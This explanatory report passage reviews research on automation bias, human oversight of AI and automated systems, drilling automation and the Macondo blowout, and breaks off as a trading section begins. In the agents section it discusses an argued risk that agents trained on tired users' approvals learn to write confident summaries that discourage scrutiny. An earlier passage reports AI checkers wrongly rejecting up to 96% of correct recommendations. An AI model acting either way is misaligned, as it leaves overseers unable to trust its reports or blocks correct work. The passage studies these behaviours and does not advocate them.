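An explanation is most useful when it includes a claim that the reviewer can check against another source. If the explanation for a refusal is that the applicant missed three payments in May, the reviewer can look at his bank statements, which may show that he paid on time. She has nothing to check if the explanation is only that his profile indicates high risk, though it may still make her more confident in the refusal.

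Explanations can also make a reviewer too suspicious, at least when the reviewer is an AI. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on checking restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and always supplied the customer review that exposed it. The models caught at least 99% of the errors, even when the recommendation came with a false claim that somebody had verified the point in question. But as these accounts of the checking grew more detailed, the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. Labelling each review with the restaurant it described reduced these false alarms, and the two most advanced models barely reacted to the longer accounts. The experiment provides no evidence about people, but it matters to an organisation that wants one AI to check another. At a false-alarm rate of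 58%, a checker working through the 10,000 cases in the earlier example would add 5,684 errors while catching at most 200.

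## Why do people accept a machine's mistakes?

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots and students in simulated cockpits worked with computers that monitored the flight and recommended actions. They called the tendency to go along with the computer "automation bias". It leads to errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when a doctor overlooks a tumour that the program did not mark. It also leads to errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong automated advice, as when a doctor orders a biopsy because the program marked a harmless shadow, although ten years of earlier scans show the same shadow.

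### An experiment in a simulated cockpit

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a point on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and which button to press. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

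Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Failed to announce the event | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

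Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or map contradicted every one. Students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow, and their score of 6.0 on the corresponding events is inferred from the totals.

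The aided group still did better overall, giving about eleven more correct responses than the unaided group on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve where the aid failed. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) states that people without automation outperformed those with it, but this is true only of those twelve events, not of the whole task. The experiment is good evidence that automation creates new errors, but not that people would be better off without it.

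Complacency, a related problem, means monitoring an automated process too little. A trader who stops looking at her algorithm's positions is complacent even if the algorithm makes no mistakes that day, whereas automation bias shows in the decisions she makes. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed two decades of research on both in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They concluded that the two overlap, that attention is central to both, and that experts are susceptible as well as novices. Even someone who looks at the right gauge may not take in what it shows.

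### Why people go along with the machine

Much of the newer evidence comes from *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review in *AI & Society*. It covers 35 experiments published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. Trust and task difficulty were the main influences on automation bias. Professional experience gave the best protection, though experts still followed wrong advice.

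One explanation is that following the machine saves effort. Checking a loan application may mean opening three documents, while accepting the recommendation takes one click. But the students in Skitka's experiment checked less with the aid and still found the task just as difficult as without it. They were also not significantly better at following the target with the joystick. The effort they saved may have been too small to notice, or they may have stopped looking at the gauges once the aid announced the events.

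People also learn to trust a system that is usually right. Shortly before the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot in 2016, the company's president, Jon McNeill, tested the system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email in which he wrote that he had missed exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls". He knew this was not a recommended use. Trust can also spread to systems that have not proved reliable. One of the experiments that Romeo and Conti reviewed found that people carry over trust from one AI system to the next, which they rarely do with human colleagues.

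People can trust a machine that they believe is imperfect. The students in Skitka's report thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Those who estimated that it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors. Doubt may have made them check, or the students who checked may just have noticed more of the wrong instructions.

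Attention falls when errors are rare. If a system is wrong in 2% of cases and a reviewer catches 60% of its errors, she finds one in every 83 cases. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, she finds one in every 333 and may go a whole day without finding any. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed errors of omission to such lapses of vigilance. They attributed errors of commission to a failure to consider other information, combined with a belief that the machine's judgement is superior. An attentive reviewer can therefore still make errors of commission.

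People can feel less responsible when a machine shares the work. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors (the correlation was 0.44 for errors of omission and 0.66 for errors of commission). In another experiment in Skitka's report, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, and the pairs made about as many errors as the individuals. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, so the experiment did not test two people watching full time, though many real second reviewers also have other work.

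It is less clear whether making people accountable helps. In the experiments from 2000, students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Romeo and Conti conclude that accountability lacks empirical support, citing a hiring experiment in which stressing the 93 participants' responsibility did not make them check more. Accountability may work when people have to justify their results to somebody, but not when they are only reminded of their responsibility.

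A heavy workload makes people more likely to accept a machine's mistakes. In an experiment with 40 people, those with less time to decide after seeing an AI's suggestion moved closer to it, although they resisted more on a task that required spatial reasoning. A reviewer with 25 seconds per case may have no practical choice but to accept most outputs. This looks the same as automation bias, but training her to be sceptical would not give her time to check each case.

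Workers may also accept a machine's mistakes because overriding it takes time and exposes them to blame. Suppose a claims reviewer has to finish 100 files a day and spend six minutes writing a note for each override, so that ten overrides take an hour. If she follows a wrong recommendation, she can point to the system, but if she overrides a correct one, the mistake is hers alone. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. That is sensible, but they do not measure how much such targets reduce overrides.

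An organisation can have its own reasons not to doubt a machine. Kahn and colleagues describe the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system that did not use AI led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local post offices. Kahn and colleagues attribute the prosecutions partly to automation bias, since users accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence that it was wrong. But inattention cannot explain years of prosecutions. If the Post Office had accepted one person's account of the missing money, it would have had to question its evidence against the others.

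### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, argued in *Ironies of automation* (1983) that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator must then watch the process and take over when the automation fails. People are bad at watching for rare events, and taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises.

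A driller who steers every well by hand learns how the bit responds in different kinds of rock. Once software does the steering, he may take control only twice a year, usually in conditions the software cannot handle. He then needs more skill than before but has had less practice. The first drillers to use the software can still draw on years of manual work, but those who join later lack that experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training operators.

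She also saw a problem with asking a person to check a computer's decisions. If an organisation uses the computer because it can weigh more factors or weigh them faster, the operator cannot check its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Experiments support part of her argument. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but that people understood the situation less well and performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the machine selected the action as well as analysing information. Self-steering drilling systems and trading algorithms select actions, unlike programs that only mark suspicious areas on a scan.

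Jamieson and Skraaning distrust such results partly because they think complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones, so designers should learn from studying complex systems directly. However, the scattered results they collected were for normal operation and do not contradict the finding about failures. A better reason for caution is that most of these experiments used students, who had no professional skill to lose. The experiments show the effect of being out of touch with a process for an hour, but not how ten years of automation affects a driller's skill.

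### What checking changes

Romeo and Conti consider the user's own engagement the most promising place to intervene among the influences they reviewed. In the hiring experiment, participants who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions, and those who knew that the AI might be wrong checked more. Participants who saw a single overall score for each candidate checked less than those who saw separate scores for education, skills and personality, but their decisions were not significantly worse. More checking does not necessarily improve decisions, and careful people may both check more and decide better for other reasons.

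Stronger evidence comes from experiments that assigned people to different procedures. In one experiment with 199 participants, some had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's answer, wait for the answer, or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice with an explanation, but they liked these procedures less and found them more demanding. An organisation that chooses the procedure its staff prefer may therefore choose the one that lets more errors through.

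Asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer also has a weakness. They may become more complacent about the AI's later advice if it agrees with them, and they may cling to their own answer if it disagrees. How well such procedures work depends partly on the rest of the organisation.

Romeo and Conti's review cannot show how common automation bias is. They looked for studies of automation bias or over-reliance and excluded studies of trust that addressed neither, so experiments in which people relied on AI sensibly were less likely to be included. They also did not calculate an average effect, and one experiment supplied 9,000 of the 19,774 participants.

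### Do AI agents weaken their overseers?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. They summarise the problem as "Oversight degrades the overseer". An agent might edit files, run software and send messages, asking its user for permission along the way. The user has to follow the plan, judge each request and foresee its consequences, while the agent produces text faster than anyone can read it. After enough requests, the user approves them without paying close attention. The agent also does the work that used to keep the user's skills sharp, so the user gradually becomes less able to judge the agent.

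They add that training could make the problem worse. Developers often train AI systems on people's approval. If tired users approve whatever reads fluently, and developers count those approvals as successes, the next version may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. Users would then check the summaries even less closely, making their approvals a worse guide for training.

The evidence for these claims varies:

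| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| People follow wrong automated advice and lose track of automated processes | Decades of experiments, mostly with systems other than agents |
| Overseers of coding agents take shortcuts | Research on experienced developers, who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests |
| Supervising agents is dull and attention fades | Largely self-reports by users |
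| Using AI weakens thinking skills | Studies of other tasks, including one that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model |
| Approval by tired users trains agents to discourage scrutiny | An argument, which Mitchell and colleagues call a potential feedback loop |

The essay study is weak evidence for a claim about oversight. Lower brain connectivity during a task may only mean that the task was easier, and writing an essay with AI is different from supervising an agent. A study of doctors who performed colonoscopies with AI, discussed later, measures lost skill more directly. Mitchell and colleagues present no data that test the claim about agents. To test it, researchers would have to measure how many planted errors people catch before and after months of supervising agents, and compare the change with the change in colleagues who kept doing the work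 themselves.

They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions within a plan already under way. This difference is real, but it shows only that adapting will be harder, not that people will fail to adapt.

### People also reject good advice

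People can also rely on a machine too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants choose whether to base their pay on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though it made smaller errors than people did. They seemed to forgive human mistakes more readily than the model's.

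People in Berger and colleagues' data also usually kept their own answers when the AI's correct answer differed from theirs. In the experiment that asked 9,000 participants to identify aircraft, people who knew very little about AI tended to reject its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those who knew the most used it best.

Three of the studies in Romeo and Conti's review found no automation bias, and their participants mostly accepted advice that matched what they already believed. In one, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), participants were more inclined to end the contract of a teacher with a low algorithmic score if the teacher's name sounded Moroccan rather than Dutch. Reviewers like these do overrule the algorithm, but in ways that make the decisions less fair.

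### Telling justified reliance from bias

It can be reasonable to follow a machine that turns out to be wrong. If an aid is right 94% of the time and its user has no other information, her best policy is to follow it every time, including when it is wrong. An experiment that counted only how often she followed wrong advice would record the worst possible automation bias, even though she was behaving reasonably.

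Even when a reviewer can check an output, it may not be worth her time. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a check catches 60% of those errors, and each uncaught error costs $1,000, then a check saves $12 on average, ignoring wrongful overrides. At $60 an hour, that pays for 12 minutes of her time. If only 0.1% of outputs are wrong, it pays for 36 seconds. Moray and Inagaki made a similar point about monitoring in *Attention and complacency* (2000). They argued that researchers should call an operator complacent only if he checks less often than an ideal observer would, not just because he missed a failure, since even an ideal observer can't look everywhere at once.

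To separate bias from reasonable reliance, an experiment needs participants who know roughly how accurate the machine is and can consult better evidence. It also needs a comparison group that faces the same cases without the machine, because otherwise the researchers cannot tell whether the advice caused an error or the case was hard. The machine must be right in some cases and wrong in others, since a participant who rejects all its advice will never follow wrong advice but will lose the benefit of good advice.

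Skitka's cockpit experiment meets these requirements fairly well. The students knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not, so following the aid when a gauge contradicted it was an error by any standard. It is harder to say how often they should have checked the gauges, because the researchers did not state how much a missed gauge mattered compared with poor tracking. Using the aid was still reasonable. If every event counted equally and the students behaved the same way however often the aid failed, the aid would have improved their total score as long as it was wrong on fewer than about 20 events in 100.

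The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the only psychological bias it names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this bias is difficult to prove in practice because nobody may know what the unbiased decision would have been. For example, if a loan officer follows a recommendation to refuse an applicant, the bank never learns whether that applicant would have repaid.

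## Where can a human intervene while AI is drilling a well?

A drilling rig turns a bit at the end of a long string of steel pipe. Pumps push a heavy fluid called mud down the inside of the pipe and out through the bit. The mud returns up the gap between the pipe and the wall of the hole, carrying chips of rock. At intervals, the crew lines the hole with steel casing and pumps cement around it.

The weight of the mud also keeps the well under control by holding back the oil, gas and water that are under pressure in deep rock. Mud that is too heavy can crack the rock. If the mud is too light, or a cement seal leaks, fluid from the rock enters the well, which drillers call a kick. The crew can stop a kick by closing the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on top of the well, and then circulating the fluid out. If they wait too long, the kick becomes a blowout, an uncontrolled flow from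 the well.

Nobody on the rig can see a kick begin, so the crew has to infer it from measurements. Suppose the pumps have pushed 800 barrels of mud into the well and 830 barrels have come back. Unless something else explains the difference, the extra 30 came from the rock. Other signs are mud that keeps flowing after the pumps stop and an unexplained change in the pressure inside the drill pipe. All of these signs can have harmless causes. For example, a moving crane can make the rig sway enough to disturb the readings.

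### Layers of control

An automated rig has several layers of control, and the fastest act too quickly for a person to approve each step. The time scales for people in this table are rough.

| Layer | Time scale | What it controls | How a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local controllers | 25 to 30 reactions a second | Individual machines on the rig | Set limits beforehand or stop the machine |
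| Supervisory optimiser | Several seconds | The settings that local controllers follow, such as the weight on the bit | Restrict its settings or switch it off |
| Driller | Seconds to minutes | The operation as a whole | Take over, stop drilling or close the well |
| Remote centre | Minutes to hours | Usually nothing directly | Warn or advise the rig |

The optimiser may run on the rig or in a distant data centre. In *Deploying cloud-based drilling automation*, Fox draws lessons from more than 310 wells drilled with software from his employer, Corva. He reports that when a signal takes five to seven seconds to travel to the cloud and back, the software adjusts settings about as promptly as an attentive driller. At about 15 seconds, it reacts too late to some problems, such as a pipe joint that catches in the hole. At 30 seconds, it struggles where different kinds of rock alternate, because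 the rock changes before the new settings arrive. At 60 seconds, most closed-loop automation, in which software applies its own settings, becomes impractical. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and they concern drilling performance rather than safety.

A local controller reacts 150 to 180 times in six seconds. Fox therefore recommends that cloud software supervise the local controllers and leave the fast reactions to them.

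The connection delay matters much less for steering than the half-hour delay in the earlier example, which arose because the sensors were behind the bit. A bit drilling at thirty metres an hour moves only half a metre in a minute.

Fox also sets out rules for who has control. The driller sets an operating envelope, and the rig's control system automatically rejects any remote setting outside it. This protects the well even when nobody is watching, but a setting inside the envelope can still be wrong for the rock the bit has just entered.

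If communication fails, control should return to the driller immediately. The local controllers keep working, so he doesn't have to run every machine by hand, but he has to choose their settings again, and to do that well he needs to know what the software was trying to achieve. Fox recommends a display that shows whether the automation is in control, and says that several oil companies now require a reason for every automated action. If the software reduces the weight on the bit because of strong shocks, for example, the driller can check that reason against the shock readings.

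### What companies say their systems can do

In March 2026, ExxonMobil announced that it had drilled through a reservoir off Guyana using software that interpreted the rock, chose the path and ran the rig. It worked with the service company Halliburton, the automation company Sekal and the rig owner Noble. The trade magazine Offshore describes this as the first fully closed-loop well placement with complete rig automation, and says the driller did not need to intervene at the controls in the reservoir section.

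That claim is about how well the automation worked and provides little evidence about oversight. The driller may have watched closely and found nothing to correct, or he may have missed something that happened to do no harm. One successful well also doesn't show how he would have coped if the software had failed halfway through.

Offshore also reports that the service company SLB and the oil company Equinor drilled a 2.6-kilometre section off Brazil in 2024 with 99% autonomy. If the percentage refers to distance, people drilled the other 26 metres. How difficult those metres were matters more than how few there were. As Bainbridge warned, automation tends to leave people the hardest tasks. Drilling Contractor (2024) calls this the "leftover principle" and gives unexpected drilling conditions as an example.

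Automation also lets each engineer on shore support more rigs. MarineLink's *ADNOC, SLB Deploy AI Platform to Manage Drilling Operations* (2026) describes a centre that Abu Dhabi's national oil company uses to follow more than 120 rigs. The companies say the platform reduces engineering effort by 30–40% and lets engineers support two to three times more rigs "while maintaining effective oversight". But if each rig needs 30–40% less effort, an engineer can cover only about 1.4 to 1.7 times as many rigs with the same care. To cover two to three times as many, the effort per rig would have to fall by 50–67%. The rest of the gain could come from giving each rig less attention.

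According to the article, the platform can also shorten incident response by four to 12 hours. Responses must previously have taken at least that long, so the claim probably concerns slowly developing problems. A kick can reach the rig in much less than four hours, as it did at Macondo.

### Macondo: the test that failed

On 20 April 2010, the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reports that 11 people died and 17 were injured. No AI was involved. Computers displayed measurements, and people interpreted them and ran the operation. The accident is therefore evidence of how people supervise a dangerous process they cannot see, and of mistakes that someone overseeing an AI system might also make.

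The fullest timeline comes from the chief counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. BP was in charge of the well and had two managers, called well site leaders, working in shifts on the rig. Transocean owned the rig and employed the drilling crew. They had finished drilling and were preparing to leave the well temporarily, which meant replacing much of the heavy mud with lighter seawater. After that, the cement at the bottom would have to hold back the oil and gas.

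BP had already skipped one check that morning, deciding not to measure the quality of the cement around the casing. A federal panel's report, published by BSEE, the US offshore safety agency, found that BP's basis for this decision conflicted with the company's own guidelines. But the panel concluded that the decision did not cause the accident, because the cement inside the bottom of the casing had failed, and the cement around it, which the check would have measured, probably had not.

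The Macondo crew carried out the check that could have saved them, a negative pressure test. In this test, a crew lowers the pressure in the well to see whether anything leaks in. They let the remaining pressure out of the drill pipe and close it. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays at zero. At Macondo, the pressure rose again after each of three attempts, to 1,262, 773 and finally 1,400 pounds per square inch (psi). On the second attempt, about 15 barrels of seawater came out. A simple calculation, which nobody had done, would have predicted three to five.

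According to BP's witnesses, a Transocean supervisor attributed the 1,400 psi on the drill pipe to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid above a closed valve pressed on the fluid below. Every industry expert the chief counsel's team later consulted said that no such effect exists. The group repeated the test on the kill line, a second pipe connected to the same space. The kill line showed no flow or pressure for 30 minutes, and the group accepted that result and went on, although the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi. Two pipes open to the same space should show the same pressure, so something was probably blocking the kill line.

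One of the well site leaders kept returning to the 1,400 psi for so long that the crew reportedly found it funny. He had the authority to declare the test a failure and hours to ask engineers on shore. But neither company had a written standard for passing the test or required him to report the result to shore.

This account has gaps because many of the men involved died and the two well site leaders declined to speak to the chief counsel's team, which had to rely on notes of BP's interviews with them. The pressure readings are more certain because the rig sent them to shore in real time.

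### Macondo: the last hour

The crew began pumping seawater at 8:02 p.m. By about 8:50, the fluid in the well had become too light to hold back the oil and gas.

| Time | What happened | What was lacking |
|---|---|---|
| About 5:00 to 6:30 p.m. | Pressure in the drill pipe returns after each attempt to release it | Understanding |
| 7:15 to 7:45 | The kill line shows zero and the drill pipe 1,400 psi, and the group later accepts the test | Understanding |
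| About 8:50 | Oil and gas begin to enter the well | A detectable sign |
| 9:01 to 9:08 | Drill pipe pressure rises by about 100 psi when it should be falling | Attention |
| 9:08 to 9:14 | With the pumps off, fluid flows for about a minute longer than usual and pressure rises by another 250 psi | Attention |
| 9:27 to 9:30 | The crew notices that the two pipes show different pressures and stops the pumps | Understanding |
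| 9:30 to 9:38 | Pressure rises by 550 psi with the pumps off, and by 600 psi after the crew tries to release it | Understanding |
| 9:40 to 9:43 | Mud pours onto the rig floor, and the crew starts to close the blowout preventer | Time |
| 9:49 | The first explosion | Time |

The crew made the earlier signs harder to notice by doing several jobs at once. They emptied tanks into the returning fluid, switched the flow between pits and moved cranes. At about 9:10, they began sending the fluid overboard, bypassing the pits, the gas sensors and one of the two flow meters. The mudlogger, whose job was to provide a second check on the well data, was on a break of about ten minutes when the pressure began to rise. He looked back over the readings and saw nothing wrong.

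At 9:30, oil and gas had not yet passed the blowout preventer, and mud would not reach the rig floor for another 10 to 13 minutes. The chief counsel's team concluded that the crew had "plenty of time" to close the well if they had considered a kick at all. By 9:30, half an hour had passed since the first sign, far more than the two to ten minutes that Johnsen and Park allow for an unfamiliar situation.

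Transocean's investigator later called the pressure pattern "a confusing signal" that took months to explain. That is a fair warning against hindsight, but the crew could have acted without explaining it, by checking whether fluid was still flowing with the pumps off and closing the well if it was. The driller, his assistants and the mudlogger had detected a kick in the same well on 8 March, and the drillers had checked for flow and shut the well. They were drilling then, which is when most kicks occur, whereas on 20 April they believed a test had just shown that the well was sealed.

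A BP engineer in Houston had a chance to help too. At 8:52 p.m., with the rig's data on his screen, he spoke to one of the well site leaders, who mentioned problems with the test but said they had been resolved. The engineer could have asked to see the readings, and there was still time to stop. BP also had a room on shore with live data from the rig, but nobody used it to watch for kicks.

Better automation could have caught some of this. The displays had alarms, but the driller had to set the thresholds himself, and crews typically left the flow alarms off because they sounded whenever the pumps stopped or started. A computer could have tracked how much fluid went in and came out, which would have helped between 9:01 and 9:14, when the crew seems to have noticed nothing. Automation might not have helped during the test, because an alarm would have pointed the crew to a 1,400 psi reading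 they had already discussed at length and thought they had explained.

Once mud reached the rig floor, the crew had six to nine minutes to respond. They closed part of the blowout preventer at 9:41, but it did not seal at once. The well may have been sealed by 9:47, but gas had already passed the preventer and was expanding on its way up. The crew also had to choose where to send the flow. Somebody appears to have set the valves beforehand, for routine use, to send it to a separator on the rig, perhaps to avoid polluting the sea. With so little time, the crew did not change them, and the separator could not handle that much gas. Sending the flow overboard would probably have given them more time, though it may not have prevented an explosion.

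At about 9:56, after the explosions, a Transocean supervisor pressed the button to disconnect the rig from the well. The panel responded, but the rig did not disconnect, probably because the explosions had cut the cables to the seabed. Investigators found that the blowout preventer failed to seal because the drill pipe had buckled, according to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says*. The rig sank two days later, and the well flowed for 87 days.

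### Giving the driller time

The Macondo crew stopped the pumps at 9:30 to pause the process while they looked for the fault. But this did not make the well safe, because it was open and oil and gas were still flowing in. The chief counsel's team concluded that closing the well before investigating would have prevented the blowout.

In automated drilling, Safe Mode Management moves the system to a temporary safe state when something unexpected happens, giving the operator time to understand the situation before taking over. Rodica Mihai and colleagues at the Norwegian research institute NORCE discuss this approach in a paper on human oversight in complex drilling automation, which Havtil summarises. Mihai contrasts it with shutting down abruptly or leaving everything to the operator.

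This fills a gap in Fox's rule that control should return to the driller as soon as communication fails. A driller who has been watching closely may be able to take over at once, but one who has not touched the controls for hours may need several minutes. But the right safe state depends on the fault. If a sensor fails during normal drilling, the system might lift the bit, keep the mud circulating and wait. If the well is taking a kick, waiting with the well open lets in more gas. A system that cannot tell these situations apart may choose the wrong safe state, so it helps most if it can at least rule out a kick.

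DigiWells (2025), a Norwegian research programme, describes a system already in use that detects faults and helps drillers stay within a safe operating envelope. All floating rigs on the Norwegian continental shelf were due to have it by the end of the year. NORCE brought these products to market through Sekal, so its researchers know the technology well, but the institute has an interest in its success.

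The NORCE paper illustrates the risks with three hypothetical scenarios. In the first, an autonomous drilling system acts on uncertain data, and the driller cannot see enough of its reasoning to intervene in time. The second involves managed pressure drilling, in which a valve on the returning mud keeps the pressure in the well within narrow limits. An AI system controls the valve, and its supervisor loses track of the situation because they cannot see the basis for its decisions. In the third, a language model writes a drilling plan that contains errors, and people use the plan without understanding the model's limits.

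These scenarios cannot show how often such failures happen, but something like the valve scenario has happened with ordinary automation. *Reporting of incidents in automated systems during drilling operations* (Ottermo, Wille and colleagues, 2023) describes an incident on the rig Mærsk Gallant in which a faulty sensor caused an automatically controlled valve to open too far. This left the pressure in the well too low until the crew worked out what was happening.

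Errors in a drilling plan are easier to catch because an engineer can check the plan against independent calculations before drilling starts. But a mistake in the expected pressures could carry over into the operation. A driller who uses those numbers to judge whether a reading is normal may mistake a warning sign for an expected result.

### What Norway's regulator found

The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report of an audit of technology development* (2021) describes how automated drilling was overseen on the Transocean Enabler. The authority, now called Havtil, visited the rig in October 2021 while it was drilling for Equinor. It found six breaches of the regulations, covering training, procedures, alarms, workload, the analysis of new technology and Equinor's own follow-up.

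Automation was the default on the rig, and some of the crew said that the threshold for taking manual control was high. Most were unaware of the risks of switching between automatic and manual operation. Equinor measured Transocean partly on speed and on how efficiently it used the automation, and the auditors saw 28 indicators that timed individual tasks in minutes and seconds. A driller who stops the automation to check an odd reading loses time against these targets, even if stopping was the right decision. The audit does not establish that the targets discouraged drillers from taking over.

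Drillers could spend three to six hours, and sometimes a whole shift, in the operator's chair without relief. People who joined after the system was installed had received little practical training, such as simulator exercises. Transocean could not show that anyone had analysed whether the crew could respond to the alarms in time, for instance by comparing the alarm rate with the guideline of one every ten minutes. The rig had software for early kick detection, an improvement on the company's equipment at Macondo eleven years earlier, but the local procedures did not describe the software or how to use it.

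The software had also changed about 300 times since installation. Transocean had mostly assessed the risks within each update, and could not show how it had dealt with the effects of many updates on the operation. A driller might therefore learn how the system behaves near its limits, then find months later that it behaves differently.

The audit covered one rig five years ago, and both companies may have corrected these faults since. Other evidence suggests that the faults were not unique to that rig. *Challenges and Opportunities of Implementing the Operators' Perspective* (Holen, Aalberg and Johnsen, 2023) reports interviews with 27 professionals connected with two drilling automation projects. The interviewees complained of too many alarms and of systems that were hard to understand. When the automation reached its limits, it switched itself off, leaving the operator to decide what to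 do next without a clear picture of the situation. Some suppliers thought nobody would need training once robots arrived, and companies sometimes sent untrained people offshore.

The interviews also revealed the opposite problem, with crews leaving automation off when they could have used it. In an earlier project, a crew refused to work with a pipe-handling robot, which went back to shore. Involving users early seems to help. The Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, summarising a study by the research institute SINTEF, reports positive feedback from projects that designed their systems around users.

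### The missing incident data

Nobody can yet say how often drillers successfully correct automated systems. Ottermo and colleagues studied incident reporting for the Norwegian regulator and found no standard way of reporting incidents that would let companies share and compare them. Companies also lacked well-established internal rules on which incidents and near misses to report.

The most useful events may therefore go unrecorded. Suppose a driller sees the software putting too much weight on the bit, takes over and prevents damage. If he carries on, nobody else learns that the software made a mistake or that he caught it. If he has to write a report, he has less time to watch the well, which is why people in the industry told Ottermo and colleagues that they worried about more reporting. The researchers recommend automatic reporting with standard categories.

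To work out drillers' hit and false-alarm rates, researchers would need to know when drillers overrode the system, which overrides were wrong, and which errors drillers missed. They would also need the hours of automated drilling, because ten overrides in a day is a much higher rate than ten in a year. The published figures from Guyana, Abu Dhabi and Corva mostly measure speed and efficiency, so they can't be used to calculate these rates.

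A recorder that stored measurements, commands, alarms and screen displays would supply much of this without extra work for the driller. It would also have to send its data to shore. At Macondo, the data from the only flow meter that could still measure the fluid going overboard sank with the rig.

### What the driller, the engineer and the manager can do

The driller has the most power once drilling has started. He can reject a setting, steer by hand or stop the bit, and he has minutes to do so if the path or weight is wrong. He cannot approve a local controller's reactions, so he has to set its limits beforehand. Before a test, he can insist on written figures for the expected pressures and volumes, and on a result at which everyone will stop. If he suspects a kick, he should be able to check for flow and close the well without asking anyone.

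The driller will sometimes close the well unnecessarily. Suppose an unnecessary closure costs $50,000 in lost time and a missed kick costs $50 million on average. Closing the well is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a kick is above one in 1,000, provided that closing it prevents the loss. After the March kick at Macondo, BP told its staff to "be prepared to have some false alarms and not be afraid of it". Drillers are more likely to follow such advice if nobody counts the lost time against them.

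A remote engineer is usually too far from the controls to stop a fast kick, but she can intervene at the pauses between stages of the work. A company could require the crew to send her the results of every critical test and wait for her approval to continue. Even if she covers a dozen rigs, she would then be involved when a mistake matters most. She should look at the pressure readings herself before hearing the crew's explanation, since the men at Macondo had convinced each other of a wrong one. Between tests, she can look for slow trends that the driller may miss, such as wear or drift from the planned path.

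A manager can do the most in the weeks and months before a kick. Once the company has decided to drill, she decides how many rigs each engineer covers, how much simulator training drillers get, who checks software updates and whether the contract rewards speed alone. She can also withdraw an automated system that crews cannot understand or control. During a kick, she may not hear of the problem in time. When the first explosion hit the Deepwater Horizon, Transocean's most senior drilling manager on board was in the shower and did not know anything was wrong with the well.

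## Where can a human intervene while algorithms are trading?

A trader decides what to buy or sell, or approves a strategy that decides for her, and software handles most of the remaining steps. An order management system checks her order against the firm's limits. An execution algorithm then splits this "parent" order into many small "child" orders, because one large order would move the price against the firm. A router sends the child orders to exchanges, whose computers match them with other people's orders, and the firm's systems update its positions with the results.

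A trader can read the parent order before sending it, but nobody can read all the child orders. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. A person approving one trade per second would have needed 46 days of continuous work.

| Stage | What a person can decide | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing new code | Whether it works and every server has the right version | Days or weeks |
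| Setting limits | The largest order, position and loss the firm will accept | Hours or days |
| Watching alerts | Whether to pause an algorithm | Seconds to minutes |
| Using the kill switch | Whether to cancel all unfilled orders at once | Seconds to minutes |
| Cleaning up | How to sell unwanted holdings, or whether to ask an exchange to cancel trades | Minutes to days |

Official investigations of three trading accidents show how people used these opportunities or missed them. Knight's losses came from old code, Citigroup's from a typing error, and the flash crash of 2010 began with a large sale by a program that followed a fixed rule. Although none was a failure of machine learning, they are evidence about how people supervise fast software, whether or not it learns.

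### Knight Capital: the unread emails

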